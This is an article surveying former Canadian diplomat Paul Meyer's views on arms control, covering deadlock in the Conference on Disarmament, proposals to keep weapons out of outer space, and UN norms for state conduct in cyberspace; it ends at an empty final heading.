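# Paul Meyer on arms control for autonomous weapons, cyberspace and outer space

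## Meyer's career and the UN forums that negotiate arms control

Paul Meyer is a former Canadian diplomat who writes about arms control, the agreements in which states limit the weapons they build, hold or use. Meyer's main subjects are nuclear weapons, outer space and cyberspace. Meyer writes much less about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. Governments that want a treaty on any of these subjects need a forum in which to negotiate it, and in several of the available forums a single state can stop the talks. Meyer represented Canada for four years in one of them, the Conference on Disarmament (CD) in Geneva, whose 65 member states have not produced a treaty since 1996.

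### Diplomat, then writer

Meyer spent 35 years in Canada's foreign service. A biography from the Centre for International Policy Studies (CIPS) at the University of Ottawa lists postings in Oslo, Moscow, Brussels (at NATO), Washington and Tokyo. Meyer was later ambassador in Geneva to the United Nations and the Conference on Disarmament (CD), from 2003 to 2007. In Ottawa, Meyer was director general for international security from 1998 to 2001 and director general for security and intelligence from 2007 to 2010.

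Since 2011 Meyer has taught diplomacy at Simon Fraser University in Vancouver and advised ICT4Peace, an organisation that works on information technology and international security. He is also a founding fellow of the Outer Space Institute. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research's profile page, *Paul Meyer*, lists him as a senior fellow in its programmes on weapons of mass destruction and on space security. From 2017 to 2021 he chaired the Canadian Pugwash Group, part of a scientists' movement that won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. He is now a director of the group, although some profiles, such as *Paul Meyer* on the Toda Peace Institute's website, still list him as chair.

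### How a subject becomes a treaty

States can restrain weapons through legally binding instruments or through norms of responsible state behaviour. A legally binding instrument is a treaty, or a protocol to one, that obliges the states that join it. A norm is a standard that states have agreed to follow voluntarily, so a state that ignores it does not violate a treaty.

Negotiations that require consensus often produce voluntary agreements. Governments first expected the 2001 UN conference on the illicit trade in small arms to produce a binding instrument, but it adopted a set of political commitments by consensus. States later agreed on an instrument for marking and tracing these weapons, which was also not legally binding. Johnson (2005) reported in *Enhanced Participation and Politicking* that 25 states abstained on it in the General Assembly because they thought a voluntary instrument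 was inadequate.

Making a treaty normally takes five steps. The proposed ban on producing fissile material, the essential ingredient of nuclear weapons, has gone through some of them.

1. Agenda. The members of a forum agree to list the subject. In the CD this is routine: the Conference on Disarmament adopted seven subjects for its 2026 session, much the same seven as twenty years earlier.
2. Mandate. The members decide what a working body may do with the subject. A mandate to negotiate allows it to draft a treaty, while a mandate to discuss allows it to exchange views and report. The CD agreed on a negotiating mandate for the fissile material ban in 1995.
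3. Negotiation. Delegates bargain over a text, under a chair and a timetable that the members must also approve. On fissile material the CD began this work in late summer 1998 and could not agree to resume it the following January.
4. Adoption. The forum approves the finished text, or the UN General Assembly does.
5. Ratification. Each government decides whether to join. The treaty takes effect once enough have done so.

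The CD requires consensus for every decision, from procedural matters to the adoption of a text. Ebo and Prizeman (2026) explain in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*, a paper for the UN's disarmament office, that consensus means the absence of a formal objection, which is less than unanimous approval. A state can record its disagreement with part of a text and still let the text pass, as the United States did with four paragraphs of a UN cyber group's report in July 2025. But a single formal objection blocks a decision. Because the CD's mandates lapse at the end of each year, a state that did not object one year can do so the next.

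A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which studies a subject and reports to the UN, also needs every expert's agreement to make recommendations. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons, runs by consensus too. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the CCW's November 2026 talks ended without a mandate for a treaty after Russia blocked negotiations.

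The General Assembly can adopt texts by vote, without consensus. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament, voted on 49 of the 63 drafts it adopted at the Assembly's eightieth session. Supporters of a blocked treaty have taken it to the Assembly more than once. In 1996 India blocked the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in the Conference on Disarmament (CD), so Australia took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it despite India's vote against. Australia and Russia insisted that this should set no precedent. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons, at a conference that required consensus. Its supporters took it to the Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. The treaty entered into force on 24 December 2014, according to the ATT Secretariat's *Final Report* (2026).

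The outvoted states took on no obligations by losing. They would have to ratify first.

### What Meyer thinks is wrong with the CD

In *The Conference on Disarmament*, an article for the Arms Control Association in late 2006, Meyer, then still ambassador, wrote that there was "nothing wrong at the CD that a little concerted diplomacy cannot fix". Meyer attributed the deadlock to competing national priorities. Developed countries wanted the fissile material ban first, developing countries wanted nuclear disarmament, and Russia and China wanted the prevention of an arms race in outer space (PAROS). A fourth subject was a guarantee that nuclear-armed states would never use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against states without them. Canada suggested a package of negotiations on fissile material and discussions on the other three subjects.

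On 29 May 2009 the Conference on Disarmament (CD) adopted a programme of work for the first time in 11 years. The programme included a mandate to negotiate on fissile material and offered each group of states something on the other subjects. The CD still had to name chairs and set a timetable. In *Breakthrough and Breakdown at the Conference on Disarmament*, written for the Arms Control Association the same year, Meyer described what followed. Pakistan proposed that no chair should come from a permanent member of the Security Council, a member of a military alliance or a state outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), conditions that would have excluded Pakistan itself. China complained that the CD's president had submitted two draft decisions instead of one, and asked for more time. When the next president merged the two, Pakistan objected to the introductory wording. By 20 August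 there was still no agreement, and the programme was due to expire at the end of the year.

Meyer surmised that Pakistan probably wanted to catch up with India's stock of fissile material before accepting a limit, and that China probably wanted to keep the option of producing more.

By 2021 Meyer was writing that a business with the Conference on Disarmament's record would have gone bankrupt years before. He blamed several of its practices. Members applied the consensus rule to every decision, however minor, and linked their four main subjects so tightly that none could advance unless all did. Consultations were private and the annual reports recorded only that they had failed, so a state could block a programme without outsiders learning which one had done so. The presidency passed through six countries a year, leaving each a few weeks. A programme proposed in 2020, which also failed, would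 have given each working body five half-day meetings.

The CD has since set up five subsidiary bodies covering its whole agenda, under a decision of 14 June 2024 reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026*. Less than four months earlier, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had spoken of the CD's "total deadlock", according to NTI's *Conference on Disarmament (CD)*. The members have therefore been able to hold discussions, but Meyer complains about the lack of negotiations, and in February 2026 Ebo and Prizeman still found no agreement on a mandate to negotiate.

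Meyer has supported reforms to the Conference on Disarmament (CD), including a 2019 Dutch proposal to treat the programme of work as a simple planning tool and settle the contested mandates separately. The members did not take it up. Meyer would prefer to move negotiations out of the CD. A group of states could ask the General Assembly to authorise them, or call a conference of their own, as governments did for the bans on landmines and cluster munitions. In a lecture in Ottawa in November 2022, he said that to keep the fissile material ban in "this moribund forum is to effectively bury it".

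### The 2005 attempt to go around the CD

Meyer had seen this remedy tried in the autumn of 2005, when Canada, Brazil, Kenya, Mexico, New Zealand and Sweden drafted a General Assembly resolution to set up four committees in Geneva, one for each blocked subject and open to every UN member. The committees on fissile material and on guarantees to non-nuclear states would negotiate, while those on nuclear disarmament and outer space had looser mandates. If the CD ever agreed on a programme of work, the committees would close and hand over their results. *Canada proposes action on the CD’s agenda* (2010) quotes the sponsors' hope that the plan would act as "a catalyst for unblocking that forum".

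All five permanent members of the Security Council opposed it, as did India and Pakistan. Johnson, who followed the session in New York, reported that the three Western nuclear powers formally protested to the six governments and lobbied members of NATO and the European Union. In a paper it circulated, the United States warned of a "phantom" CD and said it would not take part in such committees or consider itself bound by anything they agreed.

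The six never submitted the draft. Johnson says they held back largely because the CD's incoming presidents asked them to and promised a fresh effort for 2006. Meyer recalls that powerful states complained at a senior level in Ottawa, the Canadian delegation received instructions to drop the draft, and the other sponsors then backed away. Both accounts can be true, since the presidents' request would have let the sponsors withdraw without embarrassment. Meyer led the Canadian delegation and was well placed to know about the instructions, but he also had a stake in the plan and does not name any government that applied the pressure.

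The new effort gave each agenda item a week of discussion in 2006, but the discussions had no official status. In March 2010, Canada's ambassador suggested revisiting the 2005 plan, but in the 2022 lecture Meyer listed Canada among the states insisting that fissile material talks be held only in the CD. The Canadian delegation's language has since moved somewhat closer to Meyer's. In January 2025, the delegation urged the CD to get past "the zero-sum game of de facto vetoes".

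### Treaties without the major powers

Defenders of the CD reply that consensus keeps the states with the most weapons in the room. APP's *International security environment deteriorated markedly* (2026) reports the case made by Tahir Hussain Andrabi, the Pakistani diplomat who took over the presidency in August 2026. Andrabi said that the CD brings together all militarily significant states and that it negotiated landmark treaties under essentially the same rules. He argued that the forum is not at fault when its members cannot agree on a goal.

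The consensus rule cannot explain the deadlock alone, because the CD concluded a ban on chemical weapons and then the nuclear test ban within a few years of the Cold War's end. Meyer partly agrees, and has written that political will matters more than timing. But the rule does allow one unwilling state in the CD to stop all the others. Reaching Critical Will (2009), a disarmament group that monitors the talks, called this a "tyranny of the minority". The security argument also fits some decisions much better than others. A government may have vital reasons to refuse a treaty, which it can always do by not ratifying. It is hard to see what vital interest depended on the number of documents in the 2009 proposal.

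The harder problem for Meyer is what a treaty can achieve when the states that matter most stay out, as they did with the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW). A UN conference adopted it in 2017 by 122 votes to 1, with one abstention, and it entered into force in January 2021. None of the five NPT-recognised nuclear-weapon states took part. France told the First Committee that the treaty would not lead to the dismantling of any weapons.

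Meyer nevertheless supports the TPNW and has argued that Canada should sign it, according to Simon Fraser University's *Research Spotlight*. He thinks the existence of nuclear weapons is dangerous, as well as their spread, and that nobody can demonstrate that deterrence works. The treaty bans nuclear weapons, as other treaties already ban chemical and biological ones. In the 2022 lecture, he also asked Ottawa to press NATO to promise never to use nuclear weapons first, to do more with like-minded states, and to resume regular consultations with civil society.

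Negotiations that include the major powers have not produced much disarmament either. Meyer points out that every cut in nuclear forces so far came from talks between Washington and Moscow rather than multilateral negotiation under the NPT. That treaty's review conferences failed to agree on a substantive outcome in 2015 and 2022, and disputes stymied the next one too, according to the title of the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). All the major powers took part in the CD's negotiation of the test ban, but as of 2022 it was still not in force because eight states whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, had not completed the necessary steps.

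In the 2009 article, Meyer argues that writing down a widely held norm can change the behaviour even of governments that do not join at first. The landmine ban is the best support for this. Johnson reported that by 2005, 147 states had joined the ban, and the 17 that would not endorse the annual resolution on it, including the United States and Russia, abstained instead of voting against. Abstentions are weak evidence of changed behaviour, but they do suggest that open opposition had become awkward. The NPT, which Meyer also cites, supports his argument less well, because India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and have nuclear weapons, and North Korea left and built them.

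How much a country's absence weakens a ban depends on the weapon. Many countries can lay landmines, so each one that joins a ban removes some of the danger. Very few produce fissile material for weapons. In 2009 Meyer suggested negotiating a ban on that production among NPT members, partly because some of the most difficult states would be absent. These included India and Pakistan, which were both producing the material at the time. A treaty without them would not have stopped their production.

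That objection is stronger against concluding a treaty without the main holders of a weapon than against starting talks by majority vote, since the holders can attend the talks, argue their case and still decline to join the treaty. Delegates can also seek consensus even when they have the right to vote. The TPNW's rules allow decisions by a two-thirds majority if efforts to reach consensus fail, but the treaty's members never used that option at their first three meetings.

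## Proposals for preventing weapons in outer space

The prevention of an arms race in outer space (PAROS) has been on the UN's agenda since 1981 and is one of the four subjects on which the Conference on Disarmament (CD) is deadlocked. Meyer has proposed or supported several rules to prevent such a race, all of which would add to the 1967 Outer Space Treaty. One would ban all weapons in orbit, and the others would restrict particular acts, such as approaching another country's satellite without permission.

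### What the Outer Space Treaty leaves open

The 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids states from stationing nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in space, claiming territory there, or militarising the Moon and other celestial bodies. In July 1962, before the treaty, the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton nuclear weapon in space to study whether such explosions could destroy ballistic missiles. The test disabled at least six satellites, including one British and one Soviet.

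*Ballistic Missile Defence & Outer Space Security* (2020), which Meyer wrote for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, identifies two major omissions in the treaty. Its ban on weapons in orbit covers only weapons of mass destruction, and it makes no provision for its members to meet. A state can therefore put a conventional weapon in orbit, or build a ground-based missile to hit satellites, without breaking that ban. Governments have also read the treaty's phrase "peaceful purposes" loosely, to allow military activity they consider non-aggressive. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 closed part of the gap by barring the United States and the Soviet Union from developing missile defences in space, but the United States withdrew from it in 2002.

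Both superpowers tested anti-satellite weapons (ASATs) during the Cold War and then largely stopped for about 25 years. In *Disruptive Technologies and Nuclear Weapons*, a talk to a Pugwash conference in Hiroshima, Meyer (2025) listed four tests since then that produced debris. The details of the first three below come from the UNIDIR paper, and those of the Russian test come from Salter (2026), *The tragedy of the orbital commons*.

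| Test | Altitude | Debris |
|---|---|---|
| China, January 2007 | 865 km | About 2,600 trackable pieces, most of which will stay up for around 40 years |
| United States, 2008 | 240 km | Most fell out of orbit quickly |
| India, March 2019 | Just under 300 km | Some, although India had suggested there would be none |
| Russia, November 2021 | 485 km | More than 1,500 trackable pieces; the space station's crew sheltered in their capsules for two hours |

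The American test used a ship's missile-defence interceptor, which needed only new software to hit a satellite. Any ban on anti-satellite hardware would therefore have to deal with missile defences as well.

### A protocol against all weapons in orbit

In the 2020 paper, Meyer suggested an optional protocol to the Outer Space Treaty that would extend its ban on weapons of mass destruction to weapons of every kind. Canada's prime minister, Paul Martin, had called for the same extension at the General Assembly in 2004. A protocol would avoid the risks of amending the treaty and would bind only the states that accepted it, so no single country could block the others.

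Meyer expected a large majority of states to join, because nearly all states vote each year for a resolution calling for further measures against an arms race in space. In 2019 it passed by 183 votes to 2, with the United States and Israel against. These votes are weak evidence, because supporting the resolution does not oblige a government to do anything, and Meyer concedes that almost none of its supporters have made specific proposals for keeping weapons out of space.

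The major space powers could also stay out of the protocol, and they have more reason to now that joining would mean giving up weapons governments already have. In 2020 Meyer described the threat of weapons in orbit as more theoretical than practical. In September 2026 the US Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, announced that the United States had deployed "on-orbit space control weapons", according to Global News' *U.S. confirms space weapons launch for the 1st time*. In early December Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Indo-Pacific, said that China had used a weapon from space for the first time and had tried to conceal it, as Arete News reported in *U.S. and Chinese space weapons tests raise arms control stakes* (2026).

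It also would not have prohibited any of the four tests. Meyer notes in *The Russians are Coming!* that all of them used missiles that flew up from Earth to strike their targets.

Sceptics think a ban on weapons in orbit is unworkable even among willing states. Ford (2020), then a US assistant secretary of state, argues in *Arms Control in Outer Space* that nobody can define a space weapon. Anything that can manoeuvre in orbit can ram a satellite, a radio transmitter can jam one, and a spacecraft that can replace another spacecraft's fuel tank can also break that spacecraft. A broad definition would outlaw useful civilian technology, and a narrow one would miss whole classes of weapon. American and Soviet negotiators ran into this problem in 1978 and 1979, when they disagreed over technical definitions and Moscow insisted that an anti-satellite agreement cover the US space shuttle.

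Ford's second objection is that compliance would be hard to verify. Inspectors would have to examine thousands of orbiting objects at close range, and might still be unable to tell a repair craft from a weapon. In October 2017 a Russian satellite on what Moscow called an inspection mission released an object at about 250 kilometres an hour. Ford concluded that Russia had put a weapon in orbit. Before the release, the satellite's behaviour had been consistent with the official explanation.

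Ford's objections to a Russian and Chinese draft treaty also apply to Meyer's protocol, whose outline includes neither a definition nor a system of inspection. West and Doucet (2022) offer a partial answer in *A Security Regime for Outer Space*, a study for the Canadian disarmament group Project Ploughshares. They examined 56 arms control agreements and concluded that such agreements can manage technology with both peaceful and military uses. They see verification as one of several tools, along with data exchanges and openness about military activity. These tools work best when a government wants others to trust it, and would do much less to expose a government that had disguised a weapon as a repair craft.

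### Permission to approach a satellite

In a 2022 interview with SpaceWatch.Global, Meyer said that rules on what states do in space might avoid the long disagreement over what a space weapon is.

In Hiroshima, Meyer singled out a proposal, already before UN diplomats, on rendezvous and proximity operations, in which one satellite comes close to or touches another. The proposal would require a state to notify the other satellite's owner in advance and obtain its consent. Meyer presented the idea as someone else's, but said that agreement on it alone would be significant progress, because several countries now have anti-satellite weapons that attack from a nearby orbit. The rule would achieve little unless the United States, Russia and China accepted it, and any state can block it in the UN's current working group.

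A breach would often be visible from the ground. Ford himself reports that two Russian satellites launched in late 2019 manoeuvred near an American government satellite, and he says essentially anyone could check the 2017 episode against public tracking data. His evidence counts against the claim that nothing in space can be verified, because it shows that outsiders can follow where a satellite goes even when they cannot tell what it is for.

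Meyer's main fear about conflict in space is that an attack on an early-warning satellite, which watches for missile launches, could set off a nuclear war. Suppose that two nuclear-armed countries are in a crisis, and one sends an inspection satellite towards the other's early-warning satellite. Today the approach breaks no specific rule. The inspection satellite may be there to photograph the other satellite, jam it or ram it, and the owner may not find out which until it happens. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, which works on space security, warns that operators in this position may act pre-emptively to protect their satellites. They could move the early-warning satellite and perhaps lose coverage, disable the inspection satellite, or wait. If the early-warning satellite then stopped transmitting, even because of an ordinary fault, the owner's leaders might think a nuclear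 attack had begun.

With the rule in force, the first country would have to ask the other satellite's owner before sending its own. The owner could refuse, or could agree to a date and a minimum distance. If the satellite approached anyway, the owner would know of the breach early enough to protest and show other governments the tracking data before any damage occurred. A country with harmless intentions could demonstrate them, though it could no longer inspect satellites whose owners objected.

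A rule requiring permission to approach another party's satellite could not physically stop an attack, and it might make accidents more dangerous. Once operators with harmless intentions normally ask permission, an unannounced approach looks hostile. A satellite that drifted off course, or whose operator's request was lost, could then provoke a stronger reaction than it would now. The parties would need to agree on a minimum distance and a quick way to explain accidents. They would also need separate rules for lasers and jammers, which can work from a distance.

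### Satellites that serve nuclear forces

A broader proposal would ban all interference with the space-based parts of a country's nuclear forces, including the satellites that warn of missile launches and those that carry orders. Meyer calls the benefit obvious but says the ban would need wide support among nuclear-armed states and would be difficult to verify.

The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent in their 1972 agreements by promising not to interfere with the reconnaissance satellites that each used to check the other's compliance. Only two governments had to agree, and both relied on the same kind of satellite. A modern version would involve more countries, with very unequal satellite fleets.

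The owner of a protected satellite would soon know if a state destroyed it, but jamming or a brief laser attack might look like a malfunction. Even an owner who was sure of an attack might struggle to prove who was responsible. The parties would also have to decide which satellites the ban protected. Many serve several purposes, and a satellite that carries nuclear orders may carry ordinary military messages too. An enemy in a conventional war would have good reason to jam those messages. Owners, meanwhile, would be tempted to claim protection for as many satellites as possible.

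### A ban on destructive tests

Meyer thinks the easiest measure would be a ban on tests that destroy satellites, which he described to SpaceWatch.Global as "low hanging fruit". Violations would be hard to hide, because other countries can track the debris. All the tests so far have taken place in low orbits, so Meyer argued in 2020 that a ban would stop states from developing weapons that can reach the higher orbits of existing early-warning satellites. He suggested negotiating the ban under a General Assembly resolution or at a special conference.

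The United States pledged in 2022 never to conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles, and Salter records that 155 countries then voted at the UN for a halt to such tests. A test ban would let the four states that have already carried them out keep their missiles, and it would not cover lasers, jammers or satellites that attack other satellites. Meyer acknowledges that some governments may refuse to join for that reason.

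### The rival resolutions

The disagreement that holds up these measures dates from the start of the agenda item in 1981, when Western countries asked the General Assembly to seek a ban on anti-satellite systems and the Soviet bloc asked for a ban on stationing weapons in space. Non-aligned states suggested merging the two resolutions, but the sponsors refused, and the Assembly adopted both. A committee of the CD then discussed the subject from 1985 to 1994 without reaching agreement.

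The current resolutions divide governments in much the same way. Russia and its partners sponsor one on "no first placement" of weapons in space, while the United States and its allies sponsor another against destructive tests of missiles fired from Earth. Each resolution mainly restricts what its sponsors fear from the other side, since Russia and China worry about American missile defences in orbit and the United States worries about missiles aimed at its satellites. The "no first placement" pledge also loses its force once any state has placed a weapon in space. In Meyer's view, the two resolutions have shown that states lack a common approach and have not helped to create one.

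The second dispute is over legal form. Russia and China want a treaty, and submitted a draft to the CD in 2008 and a revision in 2014. The treaty would prohibit placing weapons in space and using or threatening force against objects there. The United States objected that the draft had no means of verification and did not ban ground-based ASATs. Russia and China replied that a ban on using force would remove the incentive to build such weapons. This reply is unconvincing, because a government that expected others to break the ban in wartime would still want them.

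The United States has preferred voluntary measures, which Russia and China consider no substitute for a treaty. Meyer criticizes both sides. He noted in 2020 that the United States said it was open to space arms control in principle but had neither proposed an agreement nor endorsed anyone else's. He also noted that Russia and China had kept their draft treaty in the Conference on Disarmament, where it could not advance. He considers a measure's legal status secondary if states agree on its substance and act in good faith. States can adopt a voluntary measure quickly, as the American pledge shows, but a later government can drop it just as quickly.

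An earlier UN working group, which met in 2022 and 2023, ended without a consensus report, largely because of Russia, according to the Stimson Center's *Shifting Out of Neutral*. The current open-ended working group (OEWG) has a four-year mandate and covers treaties and voluntary measures. In November 2025, Meyer complained that "increasingly tiresome debates" about legal form had undermined the group's first year. Jessica West, who co-wrote the Project Ploughshares study, saw cautious progress in the July 2025 session but silence on key threats.

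The UN group's second year of talks on space arms ended in Geneva in late 2026 with very little progress, according to Newsroom America's *UN Space Arms Talks Stall as Military Space Race Accelerates* (2026), which relays a report by Breaking Defense. The group's recommendations are due in mid-2028. *Concrete Measures and Language on Addressing Space Threats*, an account by the Vienna disarmament centre VCDNP, mentions Pakistan's early proposals for those recommendations and a Canadian paper on turning the norm against destructive missile tests into a treaty.

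### Meyer on Washington and Ottawa

In *US space force risks undermining space security*, Meyer (2018) objected mainly to the thinking behind President Trump's order that year to create a US Space Force. He argued that calling space a "warfighting domain" that America must dominate disregarded the peaceful orientation of the Outer Space Treaty. He thought the policy would damage relations with China and Russia, and observed that the administration had no diplomatic plan to go with it. That August, the US official responsible for arms control told the Conference on Disarmament that any agreement on space weapons was "unverifiable at this time", and she offered no proposal of her own.

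The administration replied that its rivals had already made space a battlefield, and its intelligence chief reported that both Russia and China were developing anti-satellite weapons. China's 2007 test partly supports this. Creating a new branch of the armed forces does not in itself violate the treaty, since military satellites have operated from the start of the space age. Meyer's complaint about diplomacy is weaker now than when he made it, because the American pledge of 2022 and the resolution that followed partly addressed it.

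Meyer criticises Canada for having good ideas but failing to promote them vigorously. In 2007 it proposed a moratorium on ASAT tests, and in 2009 it suggested that states pledge not to place weapons in space, conduct destructive tests or use a satellite as a weapon. In 2022 he welcomed Canada's renewed call for a test ban, but urged it to build a coalition and take the proposal to a suitable forum. He has said that states with expertise in space should stop behaving as "passive onlookers". The 2026 working paper partly meets his requests, though it only explores the possibility of a treaty.

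*Moving beyond the sanctuary paradigm*, a paper by other Canadian analysts, argues that diplomacy will not prevent conflict in space and that Canada should instead work with its allies to deter attacks on satellites. It also recommends that any capabilities Canada develops for this purpose not create debris. Canada could follow that advice and still campaign for a ban on destructive tests.

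## Rules for state conduct in cyberspace

The UN's talks on cyberspace have produced more agreement than its talks on space weapons, although all of it is voluntary. In 2015 a group of government experts listed 11 norms of responsible state behaviour, and the General Assembly called on every state to be guided by them. Meyer, who follows the subject for ICT4Peace, thinks the norms are good but that governments routinely break them. Most of his proposals since then are about making states keep promises they have already made.

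### The UN groups and the 11 norms

Russia put information technology and international security on the General Assembly's agenda in 1998. The Assembly first gave the subject to Groups of Governmental Experts (GGEs), which meet in private. It later added open-ended working groups (OEWGs), which any member state can join. Six expert groups and two working groups preceded the present forum, according to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*.

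| Group | Years | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2004–05 | No report |
| Experts | 2009–10 | Advice that states discuss norms |
| Experts | 2012–13 | Agreement that international law applies to cyberspace |
| Experts | 2014–15 | The 11 norms |
| Experts | 2016–17 | No report |
| Experts | 2019–21 | Consensus report |
| First open working group | 2019–21 | Consensus report, plus a chair's summary of disputed proposals |
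| Second open working group | 2021–25 | Consensus report creating a permanent forum |

The first group failed partly because its experts disagreed about whether security meant only protecting computer systems or also controlling the information they carry. Russia and China take the wider view. In 2011 they proposed a voluntary code of conduct under which states would promise not to spread "information weapons", a term nobody had defined. In a chapter of *International Cyber Norms*, edited by Osula and Rõigas (2016), Meyer writes that the sponsors dropped this promise in 2015 but kept passages against content that incites "terrorism, separatism or extremism".

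Under the 11 norms of 2015, states should not damage infrastructure that the public depends on or attack the emergency teams that respond to computer incidents. The norms also encourage states to report software flaws so that others can fix them. This is demanding because, as Meyer (2018) pointed out in *The Struggle for Cyber Peace*, governments that plan cyber attacks collect these flaws. Most of the other norms call for cooperation, such as answering another state's request for help.

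### Two rules and how to evade them

Under the norm on critical infrastructure, a state should not carry out or knowingly support an operation that breaches its obligations under international law and intentionally damages such infrastructure or impairs its use. The norm does not cover accidental damage or spying that does not disturb the system. Its scope also depends on what international law requires, which governments have not settled. Khotcholava (2026), in *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*, reports that only 37 states have published a position on the question.

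The rule on proxies bars states from using outside groups, such as criminal gangs or private hackers, to commit internationally wrongful acts. Meyer counts it among the 11 norms in the 2015 report, but the report lists it with its findings on international law. The most similar of the 11 norms is that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for such acts.

In a hypothetical case, a government pays a criminal gang to plant malware in a rival's power grid. The gang can now cut the power at any time, but the malware does nothing for months, so the infrastructure norm does not clearly apply. Then, during a border dispute, the rival's capital loses power. Engineers trace the malware to servers that the gang rented in a third country. The gang demands a ransom, and the government that hired it condemns the crime.

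The rival can show a breach of the infrastructure norm only by proving that a state knowingly supported the attack, and a breach of the rule on proxies only by proving that the gang was working for that state. An intercepted payment might prove both, but publishing it would reveal how the rival's intelligence service obtained it.

Meyer (2026) writes that planting malware in adversaries' power grids, transport controls and water systems is evidently widespread. At a UN meeting in July 2026, states complained that the distinctions between government operations, criminal groups and politically motivated hackers were becoming less clear, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*.

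### Meyer's comparison with outer space

Meyer's 2016 chapter treats outer space and cyberspace as two "security realms" with similar problems. He regarded both as commons that no state owns. Civilians were the main users of both, armed forces already operated in them, and outsiders would find it hard to verify what states did there. He also thought neither had yet become a battlefield, which left time for preventive agreements.

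Meyer also saw large differences between cyberspace and outer space. Cyberspace is man-made, mostly owned by companies and civil society, and open to anyone with a computer, whereas only ten countries could launch satellites independently at the time. Cyberspace also had no founding treaty like the one for outer space.

Meyer nevertheless predicted that cyberspace might get security rules first. He expected businesses and civil society, which had a large stake in it, to press governments to act. He also expected governments to prefer voluntary norms, which don't need a verification system. The forecast has held up fairly well. In his 2025 Hiroshima talk, Meyer called the cyber negotiations "arguably a little brighter" than those on space.

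The comparison works less well on ownership because no state can claim part of outer space, while servers and cables sit on national territory. The 2013 expert group affirmed that states have jurisdiction over them. The claim that cyberspace was still largely at peace was also doubtful by 2016. Meyer's own chapter mentions Stuxnet, the malware that destroyed centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. In *The Weaponization of Cyberspace and a New "Global Mechanism" at the UN* (2025), Meyer counted some forty states with military cyber units, most of them thought capable of offensive operations.

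### Rival groups and competing norms

Disagreement over international law apparently caused the expert group's failure in 2017. The United States wanted to spell out how the laws of war would limit cyber operations. Russia and China suspected that it wanted a legal justification for conducting such operations or for answering them with conventional weapons. In 2018 Russia proposed an open working group and the United States proposed another expert group, and the General Assembly's First Committee adopted both proposals. In *Global Cyber Security Norms*, a paper he wrote for ICT4Peace that year, Meyer called the outcome "a diplomatic debacle of sorts".

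Others were meanwhile writing their own norms. Microsoft published six in 2015, and in 2017 its president called for a "Digital Geneva Convention" that would oblige governments to treat the technology industry as neutral. The Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, an independent panel, proposed eight norms that would stop states from tampering with products or hijacking other people's devices but would still allow other attacks. Many governments, companies and civil society groups supported France's Paris Call of November 2018, but Russia, China, India, Brazil and Indonesia did not.

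Meyer worried that so many lists of norms might eventually dilute one another. For the time being he welcomed them as a sign that people outside government were paying attention, and he reminded their sponsors that only states could put the norms into effect. The dilution did not happen, as both UN groups reached consensus in 2021 and the 11 norms of 2015 are still the ones governments cite.

### The Programme of Action and the permanent forum

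By 2022 Meyer was more concerned with applying the norms than with adding to them. In *Walking the Walk* (Peace Magazine, 2022), he supported a Programme of Action on cyber security. Some 45 states had first proposed the programme, and 60 then sponsored it. It would follow the model of the UN's 2001 programme on small arms, with regular meetings of states, review conferences and technical working groups.

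Meyer complained that the sponsors had explained neither what the programme would be nor when it would start. He asked for a draft text and a clear timetable, and suggested a General Assembly resolution that autumn so that states need not wait for the second working group to finish in 2025. He found the sponsors' word "mechanism" ambiguous and preferred "forum". He argued that a permanent forum could encourage governments to report on how they were applying the norms. It could also hear from companies and civil society, and in time might develop ways to hold states to account.

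States waited for the working group anyway, and in May 2024 it set up a directory of diplomats and technical officials whom other governments can contact about a cyber incident. The directory has a standard form for messages and is tested periodically. A government that finds suspicious malware can use it to ask about the malware before retaliating, although it may not get an honest answer.

On 11 July 2025 the group adopted its final report by consensus. The report reaffirmed the 11 norms without extending them, and left open how international law applies to particular operations. It also created a permanent UN body, the Global Mechanism. Meyer had wanted such a forum to be set up about three years earlier, and had objected to that name.

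### The Global Mechanism in 2026

The Global Mechanism works in five-year cycles, with a plenary session every year and a review conference at the end. It has two thematic groups, and adding another requires consensus.

The Global Mechanism has so far dealt mostly with its own organisation. Its first session, on 30 and 31 March 2026, ended without agreement on the agenda or on who would lead the thematic groups. Iran and Russia had asked for changes to the agenda, according to Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*. Members adopted an agenda at the first full plenary, from 20 to 24 July. The chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, confirmed Australia and Egypt as leaders of the group on threats to critical infrastructure, and Malaysia and the Netherlands as leaders of the group on helping states build their defences. UNIDIR records that Nicaragua,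 Venezuela and other states questioned this procedure, and that some wanted an election or the explicit consent of all members. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, has scheduled the groups' meetings for 7 to 11 December.

The older disagreements have carried over. interface's *From launch to delivery* describes a dispute between governments that want to implement the existing framework and governments that want to expand it. Russia is in the second camp, and in July it called for legally binding agreements, as NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) reports. (NAMIB is a Russian association for information security.)

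Meyer wants companies and civil society to take part because they run most of the networks. A single state can still object to an organisation's accreditation without giving a reason. In a paper that 42 states co-sponsored, Canada and Chile had proposed that objectors publish their reasons and that a majority vote settle cases without consensus, but other states refused. The final rules require the chair to tell all members about each objection, and in January 2026 Meyer still hoped that this might discourage arbitrary ones. The first test went badly, and in July more than 30 organisations and experts protested against an "unprecedented number of objections" in Global Partners Digital's *Joint Multistakeholder Statement on the Objections to the Participation of Stakeholders* (2026).

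### Holding states to account

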